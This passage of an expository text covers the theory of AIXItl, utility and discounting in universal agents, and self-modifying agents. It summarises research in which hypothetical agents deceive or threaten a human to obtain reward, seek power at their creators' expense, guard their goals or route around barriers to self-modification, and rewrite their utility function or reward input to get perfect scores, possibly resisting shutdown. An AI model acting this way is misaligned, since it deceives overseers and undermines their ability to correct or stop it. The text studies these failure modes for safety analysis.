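### The winner changes but the measure does not

A different program can win each cycle, and its code can be anything that fits within the limits. It might be a table of prepared responses, a planner or a learning algorithm that reorganises itself on its work tape. It may even maximise something other than reward. "Always R" is a simple example, since its actions don't depend on the rewards. To compete, it needs only an extra routine that calculates a valid claim about how much reward its actions will bring.

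AIXItl's apparent goals might therefore change from one cycle to the next, but this would not be value drift, because AIXItl always compares claims on the same scale, as lower bounds on the expected sum of rewards. The programs cannot change this through the nine steps, because AIXItl reads only a claim and an action from each program, and neither can alter the selection rule, the condition VA(p) or the list of competitors.

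A program with its own objective can thus gain control only when its proven reward is higher than that of every other program. But the highest proven claim may be well below the highest true value. At the first pull, for example, any program with a valid claim above 0.5 would win, though a policy worth 0.65 exists. A winning program could use this margin to serve its own objective, even if this reduced reward. The margin narrows if larger limits allow better programs and longer proofs.

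### How a switch can ruin a plan

A more serious weakness is that every claim assumes its program will stay in control. The true value in VA(p) is the reward p would collect if it chose every action from the present cycle up to the horizon, but AIXItl guarantees the program only the next action.

Suppose the program that starts with L has won the first cycle with its proven claim of 0.5, and L has given a reward of 0.6, leaving hypotheses q₁ and q₃. The program now proposes L again, which has a true value of 0.225, but within the time limit it finds only enough evidence for a claim of 0.1. The modest version of "always R" has a true value of 0.125 here and claims 0.12, so it wins and AIXItl pulls R. (The third program, whose plan began with R, claims 0 after this history.) If L had given no reward, only q₂ would remain, and both programs would have proposed R.

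AIXItl therefore pulls L first and then R, whatever happens. This policy scores 0.475, which is less than the winning claim of 0.5 in the first cycle. The proof of that claim was correct, but it applied to a program that would have pulled L again. So a selected program's claim can be higher than AIXItl's own score, even though every program AIXItl selects satisfies VA(p).

This can happen because VA(p) checks each claim separately. The winner's first claim was 0.5, but the expected reward of its first pull was only 0.225, and its second-cycle claims after the two possible percepts add another 0.1 each. The total is 0.425, which is less than the first claim. Hutter's condition does not require a program's claim to be at most the expected reward of the next cycle plus its expected claim afterwards. If it did, any new winner would have to claim at least as much as the old winner claimed in that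 cycle, and AIXItl's expected reward would be at least what it had claimed. The time limit makes sudden drops especially likely, because a program that is too slow in one cycle has its claim set to 0, however good its plan was.

Hutter's discussion of switching focuses mainly on how a program can become hard to replace. It may steer the environment into a situation that only it can handle well. He compares replacing such a program to taking over another player's chess game halfway through, when it is hard to continue the original strategy. Bringing in a better player after the game is usually an advantage. He expects few problems when the environment consists of separate or loosely connected episodes, since programs can then replace one another between episodes.

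### Further limits that Hutter lists

Hutter concedes that the factor 2^l is unreasonably large and describes it as a familiar drawback of voting schemes. The setup also takes far longer than any realistic number of cycles, so the limit on time per cycle matters only for an agent that runs almost forever.

Another limitation is that a program might choose good actions quickly but need an unreasonably long time to justify a high claim for them. Hutter doubts that, beyond a certain level of complexity, finding a good action can be completely separate from some kind of justification. But the justification might not translate into a numerical estimate of future reward. A chess player, for instance, may have sound reasons for a move without being able to derive a lower bound on the expected score over all computable environments.

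VA(p) may also be true but unprovable, or its shortest proof may be longer than l_P. In either case, AIXItl would ignore the program, however well it performed.

Hutter compares AIXItl to a person who thinks of several possible reactions, estimates their consequences and picks the best. He thinks AIXItl's blind search for programs and rigorous proofs takes more computing time than human deliberation, but produces actions that are at least as good. The lever example shows that this comparison depends on the limits, because a program with a better action lost when it could not prove enough in time.

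Hutter expects AIXItl's behaviour to converge to AIXI's "in some sense" as l, t and l_P grow without bound. Under AIXI's usual definition with an infinite horizon, raising these limits cannot always lead to AIXI's exact action. If it did, AIXI would be limit computable, which *On the Computability of AIXI* rules out. Convergence to nearly optimal behaviour is a more realistic hope, at least for an agent with a finite lifetime.

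Hutter remarks that "we seem to have transferred the AI problem just to a different level", where only computational questions remain. He suggests searching for programs and proofs more cleverly, perhaps with genetic algorithms or advanced theorem provers, but expects that removing the factor 2^l without losing universality will be very difficult. A related algorithm of his avoids the factor but takes even longer to set up.

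### Computable agents without proofs

Katayama's alternative, UCAI, returns to limiting the environment programs. It considers programs of any length but requires them to be in a language in which every program is certain to finish. It can therefore calculate the value of each action to any desired precision without a time limit on individual programs. Katayama describes AIXItl as limiting its environment programs too, although this description fits the approach that Hutter rejected better than it fits the nine steps.

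Ties between actions are a problem for UCAI, as they are for AIXI. Katayama solves this by randomly changing the last digits of each prior probability, so that an exact tie has probability zero and the agent is computable with probability 1. UCAI considers a wider range of hypotheses than AIXItl, which is the paper's basis for claiming that it is more powerful. This doesn't make it faster, since it still has to work through the tree of possible futures.

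Programs can also compete without proofs if they build up a track record. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops such a contest for a different purpose, decision-making by agents with limited computing power whose environment may contain predictions of their own choices. Each competing program, called a hypothesis, recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1. The programs bid in an auction, and none can bid more than its current wealth. The agent takes the option the winner recommended, and the winner pays the amount it promised and receives the actual reward.

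A program that promises a reward of 0.9 but brings in 0.5 loses 0.4 on average each time it wins, so it soon cannot afford to bid. Every program also gets small allowances that add up to infinity over time, so one that starts badly can try again. Because the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, the average amount by which the agent can overestimate its reward does too.

One of their examples is a repeated choice between a guaranteed payment x and a bet that pays the value of some distant binary digit of π. The digits appear random to anyone without the time to calculate them, though nobody has proved this. If a program recommends the bet and promises slightly less than 1/2, the bet pays at least that much on average. The agent therefore learns to bet when x is below 1/2 and to take the payment when x is above 1/2. AIXItl would give a program no credit for such a regularity without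 a proof.

Oesterheld and colleagues' agent also needs much less computing time. It is slower than the programs it tests by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes, whereas AIXItl's factor is 2^l. The researchers prove that, except in trivial cases, no such agent can be as fast as the whole class of programs it tests. However, their guarantees hold only in the long run, and the agent considers only the reward of the current round. A change of winner therefore cannot ruin a plan, since no plan extends beyond one round.

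The approximations that researchers have run are closer to AIXI than to AIXItl, which Hutter thought could be implemented directly for toy environments at best. Joel Veness and colleagues published Monte Carlo AIXI in 2011. It replaces the set of all environment programs with a mixture of simple models that predict the next symbol from the most recent ones, and it estimates the value of an action by sampling possible futures. The 2026 agent AIQI, from *A Model-Free Universal AI*, predicts total reward directly instead of sampling futures. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction but occasionally acts at random to explore. AIQI predicts the reward it will get from its own actual behaviour, including any later changes of course, whereas a claim in AIXItl is about a program that may lose control in the next cycle. The paper proves that AIQI's expected reward eventually stays within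 a chosen tolerance of the best possible if its set of candidate predictors contains one that is correct for its own behaviour. It also reports experiments with a computable approximation of AIQI.

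## What AIXI maximises, and why its formula never changes it

AIXItl evaluates all its programs by the expected sum of rewards, the same measure AIXI uses. Some people deny that this sum is a utility function. They say AIXI has only a reward channel, because the rewards come from outside, AIXI treats them as data to predict, and its definition doesn't name anything in the world as the agent's goal.

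Hutter himself calls the sum of future rewards the agent's utility. In his notation, a function r picks the reward out of a percept, so a complete history has the score

u(a₁e₁…aₘeₘ) = r(e₁) + r(e₂) + … + r(eₘ).

This rule gives every possible history a number, so it is a utility function. The objection is right that the rule alone doesn't determine which events the agent will pursue, because that also depends on who sends the rewards and what they send them for.

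Suppose a trainer gives a reward of 1 for each red block the agent sorts, and after 50 cycles starts rewarding blue blocks instead. Here are three histories of 100 cycles:

| History | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Red throughout, and the rewards never stop | 100 |
| Red throughout, and the rewards stop after cycle 50 | 50 |
| Red up to cycle 50, then blue, with a reward every time | 100 |

At the start, AIXI may expect the first history if it keeps sorting red blocks. By cycle 60 it has observed that the rewards stopped, so it expects something close to the second history if it continues. It therefore changes its actions, but each history in the table has the same score in cycle 60 as in cycle 1.

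A change in the utility function would change how the agent ranks complete histories. AIXI's formula adds up only the rewards from the current cycle k onwards, but this doesn't change the ranking, because the rewards already received are the same for every option.

### Utility functions over whole histories

In *Universal agents and utility functions*, a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, Anja Heinisch replaced AIXI's sum of rewards with a function u of the entire history. In the iterative form of AIXI, u(h aₖeₖ…aₘeₘ) replaces rₖ + … + rₘ. The prior, the alternating max and Σ operators, and the choice of action stay the same. Reward-based AIXI is the special case in which u adds up the rewards.

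Heinisch motivates the change with the example of an agent that gets its reward whenever a human called Bob pushes a button. A sufficiently smart AIXI may find that threatening or deceiving Bob works as well as helping him. A utility function could instead score patterns in the agent's observations, without a button. However, the designers have to write the function before the agent starts, whereas a trainer can decide case by case what to reward. Heinisch considers the utility-function approach strictly harder but strictly safer.

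The claim about safety is questionable, because the function still depends only on actions and percepts. A commenter on the post objected that the agent has only sensory data to distinguish real utility from apparent utility. If u counts tidy rooms in the camera image, a photograph of a tidy room held in front of the lens scores as high as a real one.

AIXI's formula could use a utility function that depends on more than percepts. Its sum already runs over environment programs q, so u could score q itself together with the agent's actions. Two programs that produce the same camera images could then get different scores if one models a world with a tidy room and the other a world with a photograph of one. But somebody would have to specify in advance how to recognise a tidy room inside an arbitrary program.

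In December 2025, Wyeth and Hutter gave a rigorous definition of history-based utility. They argue that maximising reward would lead AIXI to seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they chose, and that alignment may require a utility function that users can specify separately from the rest of the agent. Their definition covers earlier proposals, including Laurent Orseau's "knowledge-seeking" agents, which value surprising observations for their own sake.

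### Hypotheses that stop predicting

No general method can identify the environment programs that will never produce another percept, so AIXI has to keep them among its hypotheses. After a history that such a program has predicted, the probabilities of all possible next percepts add up to less than one. For u to score whole histories, there must be a rule for handling the missing probability.

The usual interpretation treats the missing probability as a chance of death. The history ends there, and the utility function u has to score the history up to that point. With rewards, the natural score is the sum collected so far. Wyeth and Hutter consider it just as natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance. The program has failed to predict anything further, so that probability could belong to any continuation. The agent then has a set of probability distributions, and Wyeth and Hutter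 evaluate a policy by its lowest expected utility over that set. They calculate this with the Choquet integral, a form of averaging that doesn't require probabilities to be additive.

In one example of a "perilous" environment, the agent chooses between actions 1 and 2 and receives a reward equal to the action's number. Each time it chooses 2, however, the environment has a one-half chance of terminating before it delivers the percept. The reward in cycle t is weighted by 2^(−t).

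| Policy | Value if termination is death | Value if termination is ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

Under the death reading, the agent that always chooses 2 is still alive to receive its reward in cycle t with probability 2^(−t), so its value, the sum of 2 · 2^(−t) · 2^(−t) over all cycles, is 2/3. Under the ignorance reading, the agent assumes the worst continuation, which in this environment still gives a reward of 1 per cycle. These assumed rewards add another 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter note only that the value is higher under the ignorance reading, but the better action also changes, from 1 for an agent that thinks it may die to 2 for an agent that merely lacks predictions.

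Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two readings agree if rewards are never negative and can be 0. The worst continuation is then a reward of 0 forever, which adds nothing to the total, just as death adds nothing. If rewards can be negative, the readings differ again, because death prevents further losses. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work by Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter on the suicidal behaviour of agents whose rewards are negative. *On the Computability of AIXI* describes a third convention, in which Hutter's iterative definition, when the horizon is infinite, conditions on the agent surviving forever. The paper gives this as one of two reasons why AIXI is not limit computable.

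Wyeth and Hutter also show that a best policy exists if u is continuous, which means that two histories have nearly the same score if they agree for long enough. A discounted sum of rewards is continuous because rewards in the distant future hardly count. Their counterexample is a game in which the agent receives a single reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the first cycle in which it takes a certain action. No policy is best, because acting one cycle later always gives a higher score, but never acting gives 0. Here u is not continuous, because the later the agent acts, the longer its history agrees with the history of never acting, yet its score approaches 1 instead of 0.

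Wyeth and Hutter also prove that if u can be computably approximated from below, so can the pessimistic value, including its maximum over all policies. They note that this approximability can help to show that AIXItl, which relies on provable lower bounds, converges, depending on the strength of its proof system. Under the death reading with negative rewards, the value cannot in general be approximated from below.

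They call their analysis exploratory and do not choose between the readings. They know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death, but they concede that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. The reading a designer picks becomes part of the agent's definition, and the agent applies it in every cycle.

### Why unbounded utilities cause trouble

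A designer might want a utility function with no upper limit, such as the number of paperclips a display shows. Suppose the display can show any whole number, and a 100-bit program can make it show 10¹⁰⁰. The universal prior gives this program a weight of 2^(−100), or about 8 × 10^(−31), so it contributes about 10⁷⁰ to the expected utility. A slightly longer program can make the display show a vastly larger number and contribute even more.

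In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, Peter de Blanc (2007) modelled the environment as an unknown function that takes a number and returns a number. The agent gives every computable function a positive probability. De Blanc showed that, in this model, a computable utility function has a finite expected value if and only if it is bounded.

De Blanc's proof uses a function similar to the "busy beaver" numbers. If all programs are listed in order, B(n) is the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs. No computable function stays above B forever, because a program could calculate any such function and then output something larger. The agent's probabilities, however, have a computable lower bound. De Blanc constructs a sequence of hypotheses that fit all the data so far and whose utilities grow as fast as B. Infinitely often, the utility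 is larger than one divided by the probability. Each time, the product of the two is at least 1, so the sum of these products cannot converge.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result from the simpler model, which has no sequence of actions and percepts, to agents like AIXI. If u depends on the percepts and a computable procedure can find percepts that guarantee arbitrarily high utility, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If a computable procedure can also find percepts that guarantee arbitrarily low utility, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. In either case, the agent cannot compare policies. New data don't help, because some extravagant hypotheses always fit the history.

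De Blanc lists several ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. One is to consider fewer environments. Another is to let u depend on something other than percepts, in which case the theorem no longer applies, but expected utility may still not be finite. He regards u's dependence on percepts as perhaps the most questionable assumption in his paper, and compares it to assuming that people care about their perception of their family rather than about their family. An uncomputable utility function can also work. For example, if the utility of a sequence of percepts is its Kolmogorov complexity, utility has no upper limit but its expected value is finite. He considers a bounded utility function the simplest remedy.

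The original AIXI avoids the problem because it sums a finite number of bounded rewards. Heinisch points out that her version also avoids it if the set of percepts and the horizon are both finite, because there are then only finitely many histories to score. Wyeth and Hutter allow infinite histories, but their continuity condition implies that u is bounded when there are finitely many actions and percepts. To allow infinite utilities, Heinisch suggests replacing the real numbers with a number system that contains infinite and infinitely small quantities, such as the Levi-Civita field.

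### What one cycle reads and what it writes

The table goes through one cycle of the earlier pseudocode so that we can check whether any step changes AIXI's utility function. It uses a general utility function u in place of the reward sum.

| Step in cycle k | What it reads | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Find the policy programs that reproduce the past actions | History | List of candidate policies |
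| Find the environment programs that reproduce the past percepts | History | List of surviving hypotheses |
| Run each candidate against each hypothesis up to cycle m | Both lists, horizon | Simulated histories |
| Score each simulated history | Utility function | One score per history |
| Weight the scores and add them up | Prior | One total per candidate |
| Choose the candidate with the highest total | Totals | Plan, including the action aₖ |
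| Act and receive a percept | Plan | aₖ and eₖ, at the end of the history |

The utility function and the prior appear only in the middle column. The agent's beliefs change only because it removes hypotheses from the list, and no step changes the weights of those that remain.

The history is the only item in the right-hand column that has to last until the next cycle. AIXI can rebuild the surviving hypotheses from the history and the prior, and it recalculates the plan from scratch. A fresh copy of AIXI given the same history would therefore choose the same action, provided it broke ties the same way. Since the agent carries forward only the history, which u takes as its input, it has no place to store a changed set of values.

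The case for a fixed utility function has three premises:

1. The definition of AIXI fixes one function u, which gives a score to every possible history, before the first cycle.
2. Every step of a cycle either reads u or does not use it, and only the history carries over to the next cycle.
3. An action can affect only the percepts that come after it.

It follows that AIXI ranks complete histories by the same u in every cycle, whatever it has done and whatever it has perceived.

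The third premise comes from Hutter's model, in which the agent and its environment exchange only actions and percepts. Neither can access the other's work tape, so nothing the agent writes on its action tape can edit u.

AIXI's values are therefore stable because it has no option to change them, whereas a person offered a pill that would change their values has that option and refuses it. If AIXI receives the observation "your utility function now counts paperclips", it adds this to the history like any other observation. If u is the sum of rewards, the message matters only as evidence about future rewards.

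AIXI cannot represent a real replacement of its utility function u, even as a hypothesis. An environment program might describe a world that contains a computer labelled "AIXI" and an engineer who rewrites its goals. But when AIXI evaluates a policy p in that world, it runs p from the current cycle to the horizon, and the engineer affects only the percepts that p receives. A candidate policy might start pursuing paperclips in cycle 20, but AIXI would judge it by u and adopt it only if it led to more utility than the alternatives. This argument relies heavily on premise 3, the one that a physical computer violates, since its memory is part of the world it acts on.

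A fixed utility function can still require an agent to change what it pursues. Let u count the red blocks the agent sees in cycles 1 to 100 and the blue blocks it sees from cycle 101 on. The agent will switch from red blocks to blue in cycle 101, which an observer might mistake for a change in its values, but it maximises the same u throughout. If it can set blue blocks aside for later in cycle 90 while losing few red ones, it will, even though seeing blue blocks does not yet add to u. If somebody had instead replaced its utility function in cycle 101 without warning, the agent would have had no reason to prepare.

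### A sum that moves along with the agent

Premise 1 involves an easily missed choice, because the sum of rewards has to end at some cycle. Hutter calls this choice of horizon the only significant arbitrariness in his model. He allows the last counted cycle to depend on the current one, in which case he writes it mₖ instead of m. A natural choice is a window of constant length, so that the agent always looks, say, 100 cycles ahead.

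Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, show how badly this can go. In their example, an agent can collect a reward only once. The reward at cycle t is t/(t+1), so it rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. The agent knows all this in advance, and at each cycle it counts only the rewards of that cycle and the next.

| Current cycle | Cash in now | Cash in next cycle | Decision |
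|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | Wait |
| 2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | Wait |
| 3 | 3/4 | 4/5 | Wait |

In every cycle, the agent plans to collect its reward in the next one, so it never collects anything, although it could have had a reward of 1/2 immediately.

In cycle 1, the agent ranks "cash in at cycle 2" above "cash in at cycle 3", because it scores the first at 2/3 and the second at 0, cycle 3 being outside its window. In cycle 2, the scores are 2/3 and 3/4, so the ranking reverses. The options are complete histories, and between the two cycles the agent has learned nothing new and nothing outside has interfered with it. The function it maximises has changed from r₁ + r₂ to r₂ + r₃, which, taken literally, is value drift.

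No step of the cycle wrote to u, though. The rule "add up this reward and the next" stays the same, but it refers to the current cycle k, so it produces a different utility function each time k increases. Premise 1 is false for such an agent, because there is no single u. Premises 2 and 3 still hold and support the weaker conclusion that neither the agent's actions nor its percepts can affect the sequence of utility functions, which the formula fixes from the start.

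The failure also involves a planning mistake. According to *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), an agent of this kind wrongly anticipates its own actions. In the iterative form of AIXI, each max stands for a later choice, and the formula evaluates all these choices by the reward sum the agent is maximising now. In cycle 1, the agent therefore assumes that it will cash in during cycle 2 because it will still be maximising r₁ + r₂, but in cycle 2 it actually maximises r₂ + r₃.

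A longer window doesn't help, because an agent that counts 100 cycles always plans to collect its reward 99 cycles later. A window that grows with the agent's age doesn't help either, though Hutter finds it appealing because people of age k rarely plan more than about k years ahead. If the window is twice as long as the agent is old, the agent in cycle 2 counts up to cycle 5 and plans to collect its reward then. In cycle 5, it counts up to cycle 14 and postpones again.

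Fixing the last cycle, m, removes the problem. If m is 10, the agent decides in cycle 1 to cash in at cycle 10, makes the same decision in cycles 2 to 9, and then collects 10/11. All three premises now hold, so the argument applies in full. However, somebody has to know the agent's lifetime in advance, and Lattimore and Hutter add that a fixed lifetime makes it impossible to study the agent's long-run behaviour.

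Removing the limit also leads to endless waiting, but for another reason. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) considers nearly the same game and lets the lifetime grow towards infinity. As it grows, the best moment to act moves further into the future, so an agent with an infinite lifetime never acts. Hutter sums this up by saying that immortal agents are lazy. Here the ranking of histories doesn't change from one cycle to the next, but no history ranks highest, as in Wyeth and Hutter's game without a best policy.

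### When discounting keeps the ranking the same

Discounting gives an agent an unlimited future without an infinite total, by giving later rewards less weight. Whether the agent's ranking of histories then stays the same depends on how the weights change as it gets older. Write d(k, t) for the weight that the agent, in cycle k, gives to a reward in cycle t. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent's plans are consistent over time in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a number αₖ such that

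d(k, t) = αₖ · d(1, t) for all t ≥ k.

The weights can all grow or shrink by a common factor, but the ratio between the weights of any two future rewards must stay the same.

For one direction of the proof, multiplying all the weights by the same positive factor multiplies the value of every policy by that factor, so the best policy remains the best. For the other direction, suppose the ratio between the weights of two future cycles changes. We can then construct an environment in which the agent must choose between a reward in one cycle and a reward in the other. If the amounts are set so that the old weights slightly favour one reward and the new weights favour the other, the agent changes its choice.

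People seem to do this. Many prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but 30 days later they would rather have 100 dollars today than 110 tomorrow. Economists often model such behaviour with hyperbolic discounting, in which a delay of n days divides the weight by 1 + κn. With κ = 0.2, the 110 dollars are worth about 15.3 at first and the 100 dollars about 14.3. Thirty days later they are worth about 92 and 100. The ratio of the later day's weight to the earlier day's has fallen from 0.97 to 0.83.

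The two-cycle window also fails the condition. In cycle 1, a reward in cycle 2 has full weight and a reward in cycle 3 has none, but in cycle 2 both have full weight. A fixed lifetime meets the condition because every reward up to cycle m always has weight 1.

Geometric discounting passes as well. It multiplies the weight by a constant γ for each cycle of delay. With γ = 0.9, the agent in the cash-in game values the options at 0.45 for cycle 1, 0.54 for cycle 2, 0.547 for cycle 3 and 0.525 for cycle 4, so it plans to cash in at cycle 3. At cycle 3, cashing in is worth 0.75 and waiting another cycle is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so it carries out its plan.

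The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that geometric discounting is the only consistent kind if weights depend on the delay alone. Lattimore and Hutter's condition is more general because it allows the weights to depend on the agent's age too. The agent can use almost any list of weights for cycles 1, 2, 3 and so on, as long as it keeps using the same list. If the weights fall more and more slowly, the agent can become more far-sighted with age. In *General Time Consistent Discounting*, a later version of their paper, Lattimore and Hutter argue that age-dependent discounting is the best model of many agents, humans in particular.

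Recent definitions of universal agents usually include the condition. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike gives the reward of cycle k the weight γₖ whatever the current cycle is, so how much that reward matters to the agent never changes. *A Model-Free Universal AI* extends its results to time-consistent sequences of weights that decay faster than a geometric sequence. For agents defined like this, premise 1 holds and the ranking of histories stays the same.

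Practical programs often cut off the calculation at a fixed depth, which brings back the moving window. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this does little harm if the weights beyond the cut-off are small. The agent's loss, measured by its weights in cycle 1, is at most roughly the sum of the differences between the weights it uses in successive cycles. With geometric discounting at γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1 and a cut-off after 50 cycles, the bound is about 0.09, while the highest possible discounted total is about 9. Rounding errors in the weights are harmless for the same reason. With the undiscounted two-cycle window, the weights change by a full unit every cycle, so the bound guarantees nothing. Even so, Lattimore and Hutter remark that game-playing programs with a fixed search depth rarely seem to have serious problems, presumably because few games reward endless delay.

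Lattimore and Hutter suggest that an agent that knows its weights will shift should treat its future selves as other players in a game, each with its own weights. In the cash-in game with a two-cycle window, this leads to two stable arrangements. The agent is ready to cash in at every odd cycle in the first and at every even cycle in the second. Under the second arrangement, the agent waits in cycle 1, knowing that it will cash in at cycle 2, and gets 2/3. But the theory gives no way to choose between the arrangements, which Lattimore and Hutter consider another reason to use consistent weights.

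They also describe an agent that in cycle 1 weights the first three rewards 2, 1 and 2, but from cycle 2 on weights the second and third rewards 3 and 1. In cycle 1 it can take a reward of 4 and get nothing afterwards, or take 1 and choose again in cycle 2. The second choice is between a reward of 3 immediately and a reward of 1 followed by 3.

| Rewards | Value in cycle 1 | Value of what remains in cycle 2 |
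|---|---|---|
| 4, then nothing | 8 | – |
| 1, then 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, then 1, then 3 | 9 | 6 |

The agent would most like 1, 1 and 3, but it knows that in cycle 2 it will take the 3 instead, which would leave it with a value of only 5. It therefore takes the 4, for a value of 8. In cycle 1, it would give up as much as 1 unit of value to bind itself to the choice it wants to make in cycle 2. An agent able to edit its own program could bind itself by changing the weights it will use later.

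## What an agent able to rewrite its own utility function would do

AIXI's formula has no action that changes its utility function, but a program on a real computer might find a way to edit its own code. An agent whose discount weights shift over time would have a reason to do this, because its later self may abandon its present plan. An agent with consistent weights has no such conflict, so whether it would rewrite its utility function depends on what it expects to happen afterwards and how it scores the result.

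### Omohundro's argument that agents protect their goals

The best-known argument against such a rewrite comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), he claims that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. He explained the drive to protect one's goals in a short conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009).

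When an agent changes its own software, the change affects everything it does from then on. More efficient algorithms will improve its performance, but a subtle change to its goals could make it behave badly, as judged by the goals it has now, for the rest of its existence. An agent that can predict these effects will therefore study itself before making changes, work out exactly what its goals are and guard them. In Omohundro's example, an agent that loves books would work against its original goal if an arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning them.

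Omohundro lists three exceptions, all of which arise because the utility function has a physical form:

- The utility function may refer to its own stored copy, for instance by counting the time during which the stored function has the value zero.
- Storing the function may take so much memory that the agent deletes parts it expects never to use.
- The agent may add a desire for costly revenge and reveal it to an opponent as a deterrent.

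He considers the first two unlikely in practice and the third more interesting. He also doubts that designers could avoid the issue by forbidding self-modification, because an intelligent agent with a reason to change itself would look for a way around any barrier, perhaps by building a separate agent to run the modified program.

The argument assumes that the agent foresees how a rewrite will change its behaviour and that it judges the outcome by its present goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalises the argument in a framework similar to AIXI's and shows what happens when either assumption fails.

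### Actions that also select a utility function

In Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent's action in cycle k consists of a world action, such as a chess move, and a choice of the utility function uₖ₊₁ that it will have in the next cycle. It can keep its current utility function by choosing uₖ₊₁ = uₖ. The agent can install any available function in any cycle, which exaggerates what real agents can do. The researchers accept this because an agent that refrains from harmful rewrites when it has every opportunity will also refrain when it has fewer.

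A utility function gives each cycle a score between 0 and 1, based on the world actions and percepts so far. The utility of a whole history is the discounted sum of these scores, with a constant discount factor γ. The score does not depend on the part of an action that selects the next utility function, so the agent has no preference for or against a rewrite for its own sake. Penalising all rewrites would be simple but would rule out useful ones, such as a change that makes the program faster and leaves its behaviour almost the same.

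In a second version of the model, the agent chooses its next policy directly. The two versions are closely related because every policy maximises some utility function, such as one that gives 1 when the latest action agrees with the policy and 0 otherwise.

Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in either version. A chess program that improves with practice still follows a single policy, which specifies what it will do after any amount of practice.

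To evaluate an action, the agent needs to know which utility function will score the future and whose policy will act in it. Everitt and colleagues define three agents that differ in these respects:

| Agent | Which utility function scores the future? | Whose policy acts in it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one installed by then | Either |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one |
| Realistic | The present one | The one installed by then |

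Let hᵢ be the record of world actions and percepts up to the end of cycle i. In cycle k, the agents maximise the expected values of these sums:

```
hedonistic:             uₖ₊₁(hₖ) + γ · uₖ₊₂(hₖ₊₁) + γ² · uₖ₊₃(hₖ₊₂) + …
ignorant and realistic: uₖ(hₖ)   + γ · uₖ(hₖ₊₁)   + γ² · uₖ(hₖ₊₂)   + …
```

The ignorant and realistic agents use the same sum but predict different histories. The ignorant agent assumes that its present policy will choose all later actions, even after a rewrite, while the realistic agent predicts what the rewritten agent would do.

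### A chess agent with a bug in its interface

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It types moves such as "Knight F3" and receives a description of the game and a reward between 0 and 1. The reward depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. The agent's initial utility function, u₁, returns the latest reward. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that replaces this function with one that always returns 1.

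Suppose that γ is 0.5 and that the agent earns an average of 0.6 per cycle as long as it tries to win. After the switch, it would have no reason to prefer one move to another, and its play would earn only 0.1 by the original function. A constant score of s per cycle adds up to s + s/2 + s/4 + … = 2s. From the first cycle that the rewrite affects, the agents therefore compare these totals:

| Agent | Keep u₁ | Switch to "always 1" | Decision |
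|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 1.2 | 2.0 | Switch |
| Ignorant | 1.2 | 1.2 | Either |
| Realistic | 1.2 | 0.2 | Keep u₁ |

The hedonistic agent expects a perfect score because it scores its future play with the new function. The realistic agent uses u₁ to score the aimless play at only 0.2. The ignorant agent also uses u₁, but it expects to keep playing well whichever function it installs. If it switches, it will get 0.2 instead of the 1.2 it predicted.

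### Why only the realistic agent is safe

According to Theorem 14 in Everitt and colleagues' paper, a policy that always installs the utility function "always 1" is optimal for a hedonistic agent. Scores never exceed 1, so no discounted sum can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 in the chess example. The rewriting policy reaches this maximum after every history. An agent that keeps u₁ can match it only if it is certain to get a perfect score in every cycle. The result holds even if the hedonistic agent correctly predicts its later behaviour.

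Everitt and colleagues worry mainly that an agent able to rewrite its own utility function might care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect scores, which could make it hard to stop. It might instead be indifferent to being shut down. They leave open which conditions would lead to each outcome.

Theorem 15 covers the ignorant agent. If two policies differ only in what they install in one particular cycle, this agent predicts the same world actions for both, because it ignores the effect of the installation. It therefore expects the same percepts, and u₁ gives them the same scores. The two policies have the same value, so the agent may pick either. It has no incentive to change itself, but it might do so by accident, for example by damaging its own circuits. An ignorant agent could even have a detailed model of its own hardware, as long as the formula it uses to choose actions ignores that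 model.

By Theorem 16, if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it installs will choose actions that are equally good according to u₁. The proof goes one cycle at a time. Suppose a replacement policy would act worse than the original after some possible percept. The replacement can do no better after any other percept, because the original is already optimal. Every percept has a positive probability in this model, so the replacement has a lower expected value and the agent does not install it. For example, if the bad percept has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the replacement's value after it is 0.4 lower, then with γ at 0.5 the replacement lowers the agent's expected total by 0.0002, which is enough to rule it out.

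Everitt and colleagues concede that a realistic agent's good performance is nearly a tautology, since the agent maximises the quantity they use to measure performance. The theorem also shows that the agent stays safe no matter how many rewrites it makes or how it breaks ties. This applies only to situations the agent's behaviour can lead to, so a replacement policy may contain terrible moves for chess positions the agent will never reach.

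Under Theorem 16, the quality of the agent's actions stays the same, but its stored utility function may change. For example, a realistic agent could replace u₁ with a function that halves every score and still make equally good choices, because both functions rank all policies in the same order.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows which actions rewrite it and what each rewrite does. Everitt and colleagues hope to replace this assumption with a general ability to learn such facts. Without this knowledge, a realistic agent could still harm itself by misjudging a rewrite's effects. An agent might also alter the chess program to send high rewards for lost games, since this changes only the input to u₁, not the function itself.

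### Why AIXI resembles the ignorant agent

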